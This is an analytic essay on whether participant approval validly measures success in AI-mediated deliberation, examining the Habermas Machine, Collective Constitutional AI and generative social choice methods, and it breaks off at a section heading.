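# Participant approval as a measure of success in AI-mediated deliberation

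## What approval measures, and why designers rely on it

In AI-mediated deliberation, an AI system collects a group's views on a question and writes a text on the group's behalf. Suppose five people disagree about lowering the voting age to 16. Each writes a paragraph in private, the system turns the paragraphs into a short statement beginning "We believe", and four of the five say they agree with it. Developers of such systems would mostly count that as a success, and five out of five as a bigger one. But the count doesn't show why the four agreed. They may have found the arguments convincing, found nothing to object to, or simply liked seeing a muddled subject put clearly.

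*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) defines deliberation as a process in which groups exchange reasons, weigh arguments and look for decisions they can justify to everyone bound by them. A mediator is the person or AI system that writes the group statement, a short account of what the members hold in common. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) includes a statement that an early AI mediator wrote from three people's opinions on speed limits. One participant wanted lower limits, to cut pollution and deaths. The other two thought the limits mostly fine, with lower ones in built-up areas or around schools. The mediator wrote that current limits were appropriate, and called for stricter enforcement near schools and better public education about the effects of driving fast, including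 pollution.

Three systems have become the main test cases. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine grew out of that speed-limit mediator and is named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which small groups submit opinions, the system writes statements, the members criticise the leading one, and the system revises it.

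In *Collective Constitutional AI*, a project of the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, members of the public helped write a "constitution", the written principles a developer uses to train a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 1,002 Americans propose principles and vote on one another's, then trained a model on those with the broadest support.

Moral-graph elicitation comes from the Meaning Alignment Institute. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used a chatbot to interview 500 Americans about what an AI should attend to when someone asks it for help with a hard personal matter, such as whether to have an abortion. The chatbot wrote up each person's answer as a short card. Participants then judged which of two cards was wiser for the situation, and the researchers combined these judgements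 into a network called the moral graph.

### The questions that pass for approval

Participants in these projects answer several different questions, the simplest being whether they agree with a statement. Tessler and colleagues asked "do you personally agree with this statement?" and offered seven answers, from strongly disagree to strongly agree. Stated agreement of this kind is endorsement. The same participants also gave preferences, which are choices or rankings among the texts on offer.

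Participants also rated quality, meaning how good a text or its argument is, whatever the reader thinks of its conclusion. In the 2022 study, Bakker and colleagues told participants to rate "general writing quality" regardless of agreement, and explained that a good statement should be clear and coherent and should justify its position. Because a single score covers both writing and argument, a 6 could reflect clear sentences or sound reasoning. The researchers also suggest that some participants may have used the quality scale as a second way to express agreement.

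Approval can also cover representation, meaning whether people recognise themselves in the result, and fairness, meaning whether they think the process treated them properly. In the moral-graph study, Klingefjord and colleagues found that 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and that 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. Someone whose value lost but who still called the graph fair has approved of the procedure, and may not much like the outcome.

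Approval is easily confused with preference. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, write that statements revised after criticism "received more approval" from participants. Much of the evidence for this measures preference. In the 2024 experiments, people picked the revised statement over the original in 64 to 68% of final choices. This is solid evidence that people preferred the revised statements, but it doesn't by itself show how many agreed with either version.

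An example with invented figures shows how much the two can differ. The five people from the voting-age group rate four statements on the seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral, and then choose one statement from each pair.

| Pair | Statement | Five ratings | Members who agree | Members who choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Each council sets its own voting age | 3, 3, 3, 2, 3 | 0 | 5 |
| A | Each school decides which pupils may vote | 2, 2, 2, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 |
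| B | Lower the age to 16 for every election | 7, 7, 7, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | Lower it for local elections, then review | 6, 6, 6, 5, 5 | 5 | 2 |

Every member prefers the council proposal to the alternative in its pair, but none of them agrees with it. In pair B, two members oppose the winner outright, while all five at least somewhat agree with the loser. A researcher who reported only preferences would rank the council proposal as the best result of the four.

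Participants can also agree with the recommendations in a statement that doesn't represent them. The participant who wanted lower speed limits could accept every recommendation in that group statement and still object to being part of a "we" that finds the present limits appropriate.

### Why designers ask the participants

Designers rely on participant approval partly because there is no correct answer against which to judge a group's statement. A checker can compare a model's summary of a news article with the article itself, but Bakker and colleagues point out that nothing comparable exists for a group's view on taxing the rich, where reasonable and well-informed people disagree. A panel of experts could score the statement, but in a dispute about values the panel would only be adding its own values. Huang and colleagues make a similar argument about principles for chatbots. They draw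 on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that the task is to find principles that people widely consider fair, rather than to discover the true moral theory and program it into machines.

A group statement is written as "we", so the group's members have an authority over it that no outside reader has. If they reject the statement, it is not theirs, even if a critic thinks it superb. Bakker and colleagues fault earlier research on summarising opinions for asking third parties whether a summary made sense and never going back to the people who held the opinions. Klingefjord and colleagues similarly define legitimacy as requiring that the people affected by a model recognise and endorse the values behind it. Approval is therefore partly a measure of the statement and partly the members' permission to issue it in their name. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues describe the AI's texts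 as proposals that participants can criticise and in the end reject, and asking for ratings is one way to give them that power.

Approval is also hard enough to win that it is informative. When group members were on different sides of the original question, the 2022 system produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with in only about 41% of rounds.

Approval ratings have large practical advantages. They provide a numerical judgment from every participant within the hour, which few if any other measures of a discussion do. That entire study, with 3,211 participants in 746 groups, cost about £46,000, or some £14 per person. Developers can also feed the ratings back into the system. One person's scores for six statements yield up to fifteen pairwise comparisons, and with enough of these, developers can train a reward model, a second model that predicts how a given person will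 respond to a text.

### What it would take for the measure to be valid

A measure is valid to the extent that it captures what its users think it captures. Reliability is whether it gives the same answer twice. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but not valid. Bakker and colleagues checked reliability carefully by having participants rate every statement twice, in a new order the second time. They excluded anyone whose two sets of ratings scored below 0.6 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is a perfect match, which removed about a third of the participants. The remaining ratings are more consistent, but they may not be valid, because people can also be consistent in rating how well a statement is written.

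Validity is the harder problem because it concerns what social scientists call a construct, something that can't be observed directly. Huang and colleagues describe the public's preferences for how a language model should behave as a latent and probably contested construct, since people also disagree about what counts as "a public" or "a preference". They openly identify steps where their procedure could have stopped reflecting those preferences. Participants voted on sentences such as "AI should be respectful". The researchers then merged overlapping sentences and reworded the results as training instructions, in this case to choose the most respectful response, and no participant had voted on the reworded text.

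Klingefjord and colleagues question an earlier step, the vote itself. One of the principles that came out of the public process was "The AI should be fun." They ask whether a person who votes for that principle holds a particular value, and whether everyone else who voted for it holds the same one.

Whether approval is a valid measure therefore depends on what it is used to show. Endorsement is close to direct evidence that members are willing to put their names to a text. It is also a fairly good sign of common ground, at least in the sense that Tessler and colleagues borrow from linguistics, which is what people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it. The 2024 paper allows that people may endorse a statement because they see it as the outcome of a fair process, a "settled disagreement", and not because it matches their own view.

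Inferring good deliberation from approval is a much larger step. According to the 2026 paper, the original design of the Habermas Machine focused on combining people's opinions fairly and deliberately did not examine their substance. Yet Tessler and colleagues concluded in 2024 that AI has the potential to "enhance collective deliberation", a broader claim than that people liked the statements. In a survey of the critics, Zaghouani finds a recurring complaint that endorsement alone is not a sufficient measure of deliberative quality. Some of the objections are philosophical. For example, Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* examines the idea of democracy that the designers built into the machine.

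### Three readings of a high score

Suppose four out of five participants agree with the voting-age statement. If their approval reflects reasoning, they agree because the group weighed the considerations well and the statement expresses the result. If it reflects acceptability, they agree because the statement stays within what each of them can live with, and the quality of the thinking behind it hardly matters. "Acceptable" here means only that people did in fact put up with the text. Whether they would have good reason to accept it under fair conditions is a separate question. If their approval reflects wording, they are responding to clear, fluent, even-tempered prose and would also have responded well to a rather different position written in the same style.

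These accounts make different predictions about what happens when an experimenter changes one feature of the statement and holds the others fixed. The experimenter could make polished wording clumsy while keeping the same position and reasons. They could change the position from "start with local elections" to "all elections at once", argued and written equally well. Or they could keep the statement's support for votes at 16 but replace the reason that people of that age can work and pay tax with the reason that 16 is an even number.

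| Feature changed | If approval follows reasoning | If approval follows acceptability | If approval follows wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording: clumsier prose | Little change | Little change | Falls |
| Content: a commitment that some members oppose | Little change, provided the argument is as good | Falls among those members | Little change |
| Reasons: weak or irrelevant ones | Falls | Little change | Little change |

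If the reasoning account is right, groups whose members weighed one another's arguments carefully should also approve of their statements more than groups whose members skimmed the arguments, even when the statements are alike.

More than one account in the table can be true at once, in proportions that vary with the topic. Some edits also fit more than one row. Deleting a specific commitment, for example, changes both wording and content, because it makes the text smoother and gives readers less to oppose.

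Bakker and colleagues came close to running the content test. For some statements, they left out the opinions of one or two of the five members without telling the group, then had everyone rate the result. Members whose opinions were left out agreed with the statements less than the others did, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale. They rated quality only 0.10 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. This counts against the account based on wording alone, because both sets of members read the same sentences. It doesn't separate the other two accounts, because leaving out a person's paragraph removes both their position and their reasons for it. Comparing members also can't show how much of everyone's approval came from the prose. The system's statements received more "excellent" ratings for quality than those of its rivals, and the researchers concede that "we do not know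 exactly why the statements are preferred."

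## How the Habermas Machine is trained and tested on approval

A session with the Habermas Machine lasts about an hour and covers three questions. The members of a group, usually five, never speak to one another. On each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, they have five minutes to write a private opinion of up to 200 words. The system turns the opinions into several group statements, which the members rate and rank. Members then privately write criticism of the statement with the best combined ranking. The system uses the criticism to write new statements, which the members also rate and rank. Finally, each member chooses between the statement that won before the criticism and the one that won after it. Members also rate their own position on every question at the start and end of the session.

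Participants rate each statement on how much they personally agree with it and on what Tessler and colleagues' 2024 paper describes as "the quality of the argument (regardless of their opinion)". The instructions two years earlier had asked about "general writing quality", so the newer question seems closer to a judgement of reasoning. But the 2024 description is the researchers' summary, not the text participants read, and the prose may still have influenced the ratings.

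### The simulated election

Members see only a few of the statements the system writes. The system has two parts, both built on Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind published in 2022. A generator with 70 billion parameters writes sixteen candidate statements from the group's opinions. A much smaller reward model then takes one member's opinion and one candidate statement at a time and scores how much the member is likely to favour that statement.

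The researchers trained the reward model with a formula called the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives two statements scores of s₁ and s₂ for a member, the predicted probability that the member prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(s₂ − s₁)). This probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead for the first gives about 73%. The system then ranks the statements for each member by score and treats the rankings as ballots.

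Suppose the voting-age group has three candidate statements instead of sixteen. "Every" would lower the voting age for every election, "Local" would lower it for local elections and then review the result, and "Keep" would leave it at 18 and teach more politics in schools. The rankings in this example are invented.

| Member | Predicted first choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every | Local | Keep |
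| 2 | Every | Local | Keep |
| 3 | Local | Every | Keep |
| 4 | Keep | Local | Every |
| 5 | Keep | Local | Every |

The Habermas Machine compares the candidates in pairs. Members 3, 4 and 5 rank "Local" above "Every", and members 1, 2 and 3 rank it above "Keep", so "Local" wins both comparisons 3–2 and becomes the group statement. If only first choices counted, "Local" would come last with one vote, behind "Every" and "Keep" with two each.

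The researchers use a voting rule called the Schulze method, which always elects the candidate that beats every other one head to head, if there is one. When there isn't, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the rule compares chains of victories and rates each chain by its narrowest win. It also stops near-duplicates from splitting the vote, which is useful when a single model has written all sixteen candidates.

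If one ballot changes so that member 3 slightly prefers "Every" to "Local", then "Every" beats both rivals 3–2 and wins, even though members 4 and 5 put it last. The same thing happened in the earlier table of invented ratings, although all five members agreed with the local compromise, which had the higher average rating, 5.6 to 4.6. The aim is a statement that everybody can endorse, but the rule selects by preference, so a bare majority can decide the winner.

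The 2022 predecessor, by Bakker and colleagues, combined the predicted scores with an adjustable formula. At one extreme it took the group's mean, and at the other it counted only the least satisfied member. The setting made no reliable difference to how much people agreed. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues argue for using rankings instead, because averaging assumes that one person's strength of feeling is comparable with another's and may reward people who exaggerate.

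No member casts any of these simulated votes. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, observe that systems of this kind use language models to infer who would approve of what, as well as to write the text. Members vote on the few statements that win simulated elections, but if the reward model wrongly gives low scores to a statement they would have liked, they never see it. The accuracy of the predictions therefore matters a good deal. An online explainer, *habermas machine*, reports a comparison from the 2024 paper's supplement in which the small reward model predicted people's rankings significantly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger and newer model that the researchers had prompted but not trained for the task.

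### Approval as target and test

The training data came from 2,473 earlier participants, who did the same exercise in 578 groups and discussed 1,630 questions. According to the explainer, the generator learned from statements that averaged above 5 out of 7 for quality. The reward model learned mainly from participants' rankings, with their quality ratings as a secondary signal. The researchers tested the finished system by having new participants rate and rank statements in the same way. They therefore trained the system to win participants' approval and evaluated it by the same measure.

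The tests aren't circular in the crudest sense, because the participants were new and the researchers kept twelve topics out of the training data to check that the results carried over. Good scores show that the system learned something general about what people approve of, but not what it learned. If the training groups gave high marks to smooth, balanced-sounding prose, the generator learned to write it, and the test groups probably liked it for the same reason. The scores would look much the same if the system had instead learned to find real agreement.

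Tessler and colleagues compared versions of the system with and without a specially trained generator, and with and without the simulated election, to see what each part contributed. They write in the 2026 paper that the election contributed most to producing statements people endorsed highly. The 2022 study, which had no critique stage, tested similar versions and gives figures for rounds in which group members started on different sides.

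| Version of the 2022 system | Divided rounds in which some statement had everyone at least somewhat agreeing |
|---|---|
| Prompted without examples | 33.8% |
| Prompted with three examples | 31.6% |
| Generator trained on statements rated highly for quality | 31.9% |
| Trained generator, plus selection by predicted agreement | 40.8% |

Training the generator on highly rated statements had no effect on unanimity. Selecting among its statements by predicted agreement raised unanimity by about nine points, although the margins of error overlap slightly. Training had a larger effect than selection on how strongly individuals agreed, with regression coefficients of 0.40 and 0.12. On unfamiliar topics the coefficients were closer, at 0.35 for training and 0.26 for selection.

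A plausible explanation is that better writing makes people who already lean towards a statement agree with it more strongly, while winning over the last dissenter takes content that suits that person. If so, wording and acceptability both contribute to approval, but in different parts of the scale. These comparisons offer less support for the reasoning account. The 2022 selection step used only predicted agreement and did not score a statement's reasons separately from its conclusion.

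### What revision adds

The critique stage most resembles deliberation, because members respond to a common text and the text then changes. Participants preferred the revised statements in 64 to 68% of final choices. This preference held in all three main groups of participants, which together had 1,692 people, and remained after the researchers controlled for statement length.

Tessler and colleagues tested whether members preferred the revised statement because they had put more work into the question by the time they saw it. People tend to value what they have worked for, which psychologists call effort justification. In the test, 245 new participants in 50 groups wrote critiques and then ranked statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had received the critiques. Members still ranked the statements that used their critiques higher, although they had put the same effort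 into both.

This well-designed check shows that what people write in their critiques affects which statements they prefer, but not what kind of improvement they were responding to. A member might object to the position, a bad reason or a clumsy sentence, and a revision that dealt with any of these would rank higher. The test would be more informative if the researchers sorted the critiques by type and compared the gains for each type.

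### Groups move closer together

Convergence is a more independent sign of success than endorsement, because the researchers did not train the system to change anyone's mind about the original question. They measured convergence as the share of a group's members on one side of a question minus the share on the other. A group that splits four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points between the start and end of the session in the three main sets of participants. In the first set, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

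The change is real but modest. In a group of five, one person crossing from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so one crossing in every five discussions would produce an average rise of eight. The unanimity figure looks more dramatic because a single holdout keeps a group from counting as unanimous.

To test whether learning what others think is enough to have the same effect, the researchers had 372 more people read and rate one another's opinions, with no group statement. Their level of agreement did not change. These groups also skipped the critique stage, which may partly explain the result, since they had less reason to keep thinking about the question. However, groups in the experiment with human mediators skipped it too, and an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds where they preferred the human's statement to the machine's, which suggests that critiques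 aren't essential. This is weaker evidence about the AI's role, because those groups had also read a machine-written statement.

Participants reported no change in their view in 60.3% of rounds, a move closer to the group's view in 30.1%, and some other change in 4.6%. Yet when asked which text best expressed their current view, they picked the final group statement in 66.6% of rounds and their own original opinion in 33.3%.

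If both sets of answers are accurate, then in at least roughly a quarter of cases someone reported no change of mind and still preferred the group's text to their own. This makes sense if the statement expressed their existing view better, or more fully, than they had managed in five minutes, but it would be odd if people approved of the statement because it had changed their thinking. I think this is some of the study's better evidence that wording matters.

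### Reflection, persuasion or conformity

People who changed their views may have reconsidered them in light of the others' reasons or gone along with what looked like the group's view, or the text itself may have persuaded them.

The design removes some of the usual pressures to conform. Members write in private and never meet face to face, and in the survey afterwards they almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. People who only read one another's opinions didn't converge, which suggests that knowing what your peers think is not enough to produce convergence. But five separate opinions show that the group disagrees, while a statement beginning "We believe" makes it look as if the group already agrees, and people could conform to that apparent consensus without feeling any pressure.

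Persuasion is a serious rival explanation because the training could reward it. People rate a statement after reading it, so their rating can rise because the statement changed their view or because it matched the view they already held. The reward model learns from both cases in the same way. Bakker and colleagues stressed in 2022 that they had not trained their model to push any position, but they also warned that a system able to persuade people could learn to do it manipulatively. Language models can change people's minds. Tessler and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories.

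The possibility matters most for the virtual citizens' assembly that Tessler and colleagues ran in 2023 with 200 people chosen to match the UK population. Every group discussed the same nine questions, and there was some evidence that groups shifted in the same direction on five of them. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not move. Under Habermas's theory, free discussion should bring separate groups to the same conclusion, but a system that made one side's case better than the other's would also have that effect. The assembly also left out the expert evidence that such bodies normally hear, so apart from what participants already knew, they could base any change of mind only on other members' opinions as the system presented them.

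The researchers checked for this kind of slant by counting how many of the statements shown to each group leaned further towards "agree" than the group's median opinion. They then tested whether groups shown more of these statements moved further towards agreement. They found no significant relationship and concluded that bias in the AI did not drive the shifts. In a similar check, they found no sign that people moved towards the majority just because they had read more statements supporting its view.

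I think that conclusion is too strong. The estimated effect of slant was 0.11, with a standard error of 0.07, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight negative effect to one about twice the estimate. The check also measures only which side a statement favors. Two statements that favor the same side can differ greatly in how persuasive they are, and a system can be persuasive without producing lopsided conclusions. The checks do make a crude political bias less likely.

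A newer experiment, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), has the same difficulty. Some participants reflected on a policy question with an AI before discussing it in a group. During discussion, the distance between the two most extreme opinions in a group shrank by an average of 0.56 points among those who had used the AI, 0.45 in a second condition and 0.37 in the control groups. The control result shows that ordinary discussion can bring people's opinions closer together without an AI.

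The researchers acknowledge that the AI could have caused the extra reconsideration by prompting thought or by steering people. They argue against steering because total opinion change, from before the reflection to after the discussion, was no greater with the AI than without it. This is reasonable evidence against a large systematic push, but the AI could still have moved people early in a direction the discussion would have taken them anyway, or pushed different people in opposite directions.

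That experiment at least asked people to reflect, which most systems for finding common ground barely do, according to Revel and Pénigaud. The Habermas Machine's critique stage asks members to find fault with the statement rather than re-examine their own position.

A fairly small change to the design would help separate the explanations. Researchers could give some groups the same statement but present it as one anonymous person's opinion. If people then changed their views less, conformity would be part of the explanation. Other groups could receive an equally well-written statement arguing for the minority's side. If people tended to follow whichever text they were given, that would point to persuasion.

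### How much weight the minority gets

A statement could win high average approval by favoring the majority. Members initially disagreed in about 77% of rounds, so this is a practical worry. To test for it, Tessler and colleagues used a language model that converts a text into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning. For each question, they drew a line from a sentence that clearly agreed with the proposal to one that clearly disagreed, and placed every opinion and group statement along it. Then they estimated how much the minority's and the majority's opinions each contributed to the group statement's position.

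Minority members made up 29% of groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, which rose to 0.36 after the critiques. In a simplified case where the majority's opinions are at +1 on a line and the minority's are at −1, this change would move the statement from 0.42 to 0.28, somewhat nearer the middle. The researchers suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revised statement includes concessions to the minority.

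This is good evidence that the system does not simply repeat the majority's view, but more limited evidence of fair treatment. The weights are averages, so the system may have neglected minorities in some groups and overcompensated in others. The line is also a rough measure, since the positions it assigned to people's written opinions correlated with their own ratings at 0.64, which leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

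A bigger limitation is that the line records only a statement's position, not its reasons. If the voting-age group's first statement is "lower the age to 16", a revision could move towards the middle by taking up the minority's worry that 16-year-olds depend on their parents. It could also do so by saying that the country should "consider" lowering the age, which answers nobody's objection. The minority weight can't distinguish the two revisions, although *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found that the more ambiguous Habermas Machine statements drew fewer "strongly agree" ratings. Measuring how strongly the minority members endorsed the revised statement would be a more direct test.

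Although the revised statements gave more weight to the minority, members' own opinions shifted on balance towards the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds, and the minority grew in 20 to 26%. Perhaps people in the minority found it easier to accept the majority's position once the statement had acknowledged their objections. They may equally have given up an argument that they had no chance to make to the others directly.

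## Votes on principles and the arithmetic of shared support

After the Habermas Machine had written its statements, its designers estimated how much weight minorities had received. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang and colleagues addressed minority influence in the vote count itself, by choosing a formula under which a large group can't win on its own.

The researchers recruited 1,002 participants to match the US adult population on age, gender, income and region, though they could not match on race with the survey company's tools. They screened out people with no knowledge of generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used a modified version of Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. The researchers supplied 21 example statements, seven of which came from principles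 that Anthropic already used. Each person had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement.

Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant entries, 275 statements remained, so the average participant voted on at most about one in seven of them. The researchers also removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of doing so. That may have been sensible engineering, but it excluded a view about what an AI ought to do for a technical reason, regardless of how many people held it.

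### Three ways to add up agreement

Suppose the participants fall into groups that tend to vote differently, and let a(s, G) stand for the share of group G that agrees with statement s. There are at least three reasonable ways to turn these shares into one score:

- Overall share: Σ w(G) × a(s, G), where w(G) is the group's fraction of all participants. This is the ordinary percentage of people who agree.
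- Product: a(s, G₁) × a(s, G₂) × …, with one factor for each group. Polis uses this score under the name "group-aware consensus".
- Minimum: min{a(s, G₁), a(s, G₂), …}, the level of agreement in the least favourable group.

Take a vote with 80 people in group A and 20 in group B. The figures are invented.

| Statement | Group A | Group B | Overall share | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
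| X | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Y | 65% | 60% | 64% | 0.39 | 0.60 |

X has 76 supporters, 72 from A and 4 from B. Y has 64, 52 from A and 12 from B. X has the higher overall share, but Y scores much higher on both the product and the minimum of the two groups' shares. Choosing Y over X loses 20 supporters in A and gains 8 in B. Both scores use each group's share, and one person in B changes their group's share four times as much as one person in A changes theirs.

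The product and the minimum can also rank statements differently. A third statement with 95% support in A and 50% in B would score higher than Y on the product (0.48 to 0.39) but lower on the minimum (0.50 to 0.60). Unlike the minimum, the product allows high support in one group to partly make up for low support in another.

The votes alone don't settle which score is right. Platforms that use the second and third scores rely on the bridging hypothesis, Revel and Pénigaud's term for the idea that a statement represents a collective if people who otherwise have little in common endorse it. This is a claim about what representation means, and someone who thinks every person should count equally can reasonably reject it. Bridging support is fairly direct evidence that a text is acceptable to people on several sides. It is much weaker evidence about reasoning, because a vague statement may bridge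 two groups only because each reads it differently.

The scores also depend on how participants are grouped. Polis places them on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together, and divides the map into clusters. Huang and colleagues got two clusters, one nearly twice the size of the other. Multiplying support across clusters protects a minority only if it forms its own cluster. If disabled participants made up 5% of each cluster and all of them rejected a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90.

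To choose principles for training, the researchers worked down from the highest product score until they had 95 distinct ideas. The last statement to qualify scored 0.723. With two groups, that means roughly 85% support in each, and neither group's support can be below 72%, even if the other group is unanimous. This demanding cutoff resulted from the number of ideas the researchers wanted. Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95, and they wanted one of similar size, partly so that their training method would work without changes. A constitution half as long would have had a higher cutoff from the same votes.

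The cut-off also needs adjusting for votes with a different number of groups, because the product shrinks as groups are added. A statement with 90% support in every group scores 0.81 with two groups and 0.59 with five.

### Who judged the model

In Constitutional AI, a model compares pairs of responses against written principles and learns from the comparisons. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public's principles and the other using the constitution Anthropic had written for its Claude models. About half of the concepts appeared in both constitutions. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and access for disabled people, and more often encouraged good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

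| Test | Judged by | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU) | Answer key | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Answer key | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Automated scoring | Less biased in all nine categories | More biased in all nine |
| Match with Americans' political opinions (OpinionQA) | Comparison with surveys | 2–3 points lower for every political group | 2–3 points higher |
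| Helpfulness | Paid raters | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness | Paid raters | 0 | 22 |

The last two rows give scores on Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess. Raters from the data-labelling company Surge AI talked to two models at once and chose the better response, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. A difference of 22 points corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons, so the raters showed little preference between the models.

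The 1,002 participants approved principles, and the two models' behaviour was then assessed using benchmarks and a separate set of paid workers. The model trained on the public's principles performed about as well as the one trained on the company's, and with less measured bias. But because the participants never judged either model, the study can't show that the public approved of the one it helped to shape.

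The political result illustrates how people can approve of a principle but not the behaviour it produces. Participants supported principles about being unbiased and objective, and the resulting model more often declined to give political opinions. The researchers think this is why its answers matched Americans' views less well across the whole political spectrum. Some people who voted for objectivity might have welcomed the model's reticence, while others might have found it evasive. The same principles seem to have had the opposite effect on factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

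Participants also voted on each principle separately, so they never said what the model should do when, for example, being helpful conflicts with being harmless. Training left such trade-offs to the model. Huang and colleagues suggest showing future participants examples of model behaviour, which would at least let them connect a principle with its consequences.

The study also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), which examines how to write and evaluate constitutions, observed that how closely a model follows a specific principle in its constitution still needed investigation. The study therefore did not link the approved principles to the model's behaviour, or that behaviour back to the people who approved the principles.

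More recently, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) treats the public model's equal or better performance as a sign that more democratic alignment is possible. The inference is only partly sound. Good benchmark scores remove the practical objection that public input might damage the model, but they don't make the process more democratic. The paper also warns that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. That description is a little unfair, since under the product score a principle needed large majorities in both clusters. But the warning holds in a broader sense, because the selected principles govern how the model behaves towards everyone, including those who voted against them.

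### Several statements instead of one

All three formulas give higher scores to statements that many people can support, and the Habermas Machine's ranked-choice rule likewise picks a single text for the whole group. In the example above, 36 of the 100 people did not agree with even the statement that best bridged the two groups. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes an alternative to choosing a single text. Its method estimates how well a statement captures each person's view and returns several statements, which may contradict one another.

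With 100 participants and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The method first looks for the statement that at least 20 people would rate as highly as possible, judged by its 20th-highest rating. It assigns that statement to the 20 people who would rate it highest, then repeats the search among the remaining 80, continuing until it has five statements. The language model GPT-4o predicts the ratings used in this process, based on each person's written answers and their ratings of a few example statements.

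The method comes with a mathematical guarantee, which the researchers call balanced justified representation. If at least 20 of the 100 people would all rate some possible statement 5 or higher, at least one of them must be assigned a statement that they rate 5 or higher. The same holds for any other rating level. Group B in the earlier example is just large enough for the guarantee to apply.

The guarantee can be met by giving only one of the 20 a sufficiently good statement, because the other 19 are too few to make a claim of their own. It also assumes that the language model always finds the best statement and predicts every rating correctly. When Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o's predictions on a seven-level scale, they were off by 0.93 levels on average. When two ratings differed, GPT-4o ordered them correctly 86.7% of the time.

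To test the method on abortion policy, the researchers generated five statements from the opinions of 100 Americans. Three were clearly pro-choice, one was pro-life, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but support for legal access in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated how well each statement captured their viewpoint, from "very poorly" to "exceptionally". Of these, 84 rated their assigned statement as capturing their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

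This is a strong result, but it isn't comparable to 84% endorsement of a common text, because the researchers assigned people to statements after seeing their ratings. They chose the assignment that gave the highest average rating with 20 people per statement. On a scale from 0 to 6, people rated their assigned statement 5.31 on average, compared with 2.74 across all the statements in the survey. Most people strongly liked one statement but didn't much like many of the others.

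A simple baseline did nearly as well. When the researchers just gave GPT-4o all the opinions and asked it for five statements, 78 people chose one of the top two ratings. A more informative comparison is the size of the largest group whose members all gave the same statement from the rival set at least a certain rating, such as "exceptionally", and all rated their own assigned statement below that level. That group had five members under the new method and nine under the baseline. Both are well below the 20 needed to show a violation of the guarantee, although the researchers could test only the ten statements in the survey.

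Someone who can merely live with a compromise would probably not say that it captures their view "exceptionally", so high scores in this experiment are less likely than high agreement scores to reflect mere acceptance. They don't show that anyone reasoned well, since the participants never saw one another's arguments. Five conflicting statements about abortion describe public opinion but don't settle what the law should be.

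In a follow-up also titled *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) limit the total number of words and divide them in proportion to support. They give the example of ten people, where nine hold one opinion and one holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length would cover everybody, but a reader would think opinion was evenly split. Under the new rule, nine tenths of the text would go to the opinion of the nine.

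They tested their system on three sets of 80 patient reviews of medicines and on comments from 41 people about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The system had a higher average score than four simpler methods on all four sets, though some differences were not statistically significant. The patients and residents never saw the statements. GPT-4o wrote them, predicted people's ratings during selection, and supplied the final scores. Its instructions for the final scoring were different and more elaborate.

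Using separate instructions was sensible because it kept the system from choosing statements with the same scores that would later evaluate it. But Boehmer and colleagues also report a relatively low correlation between the two sets of GPT-4o scores, so at least one set must be a poor guide to what these people would have said. The experiment shows that the method does well by one model's estimate of approval, but it does not show that people approve.

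### Bridging support during a war

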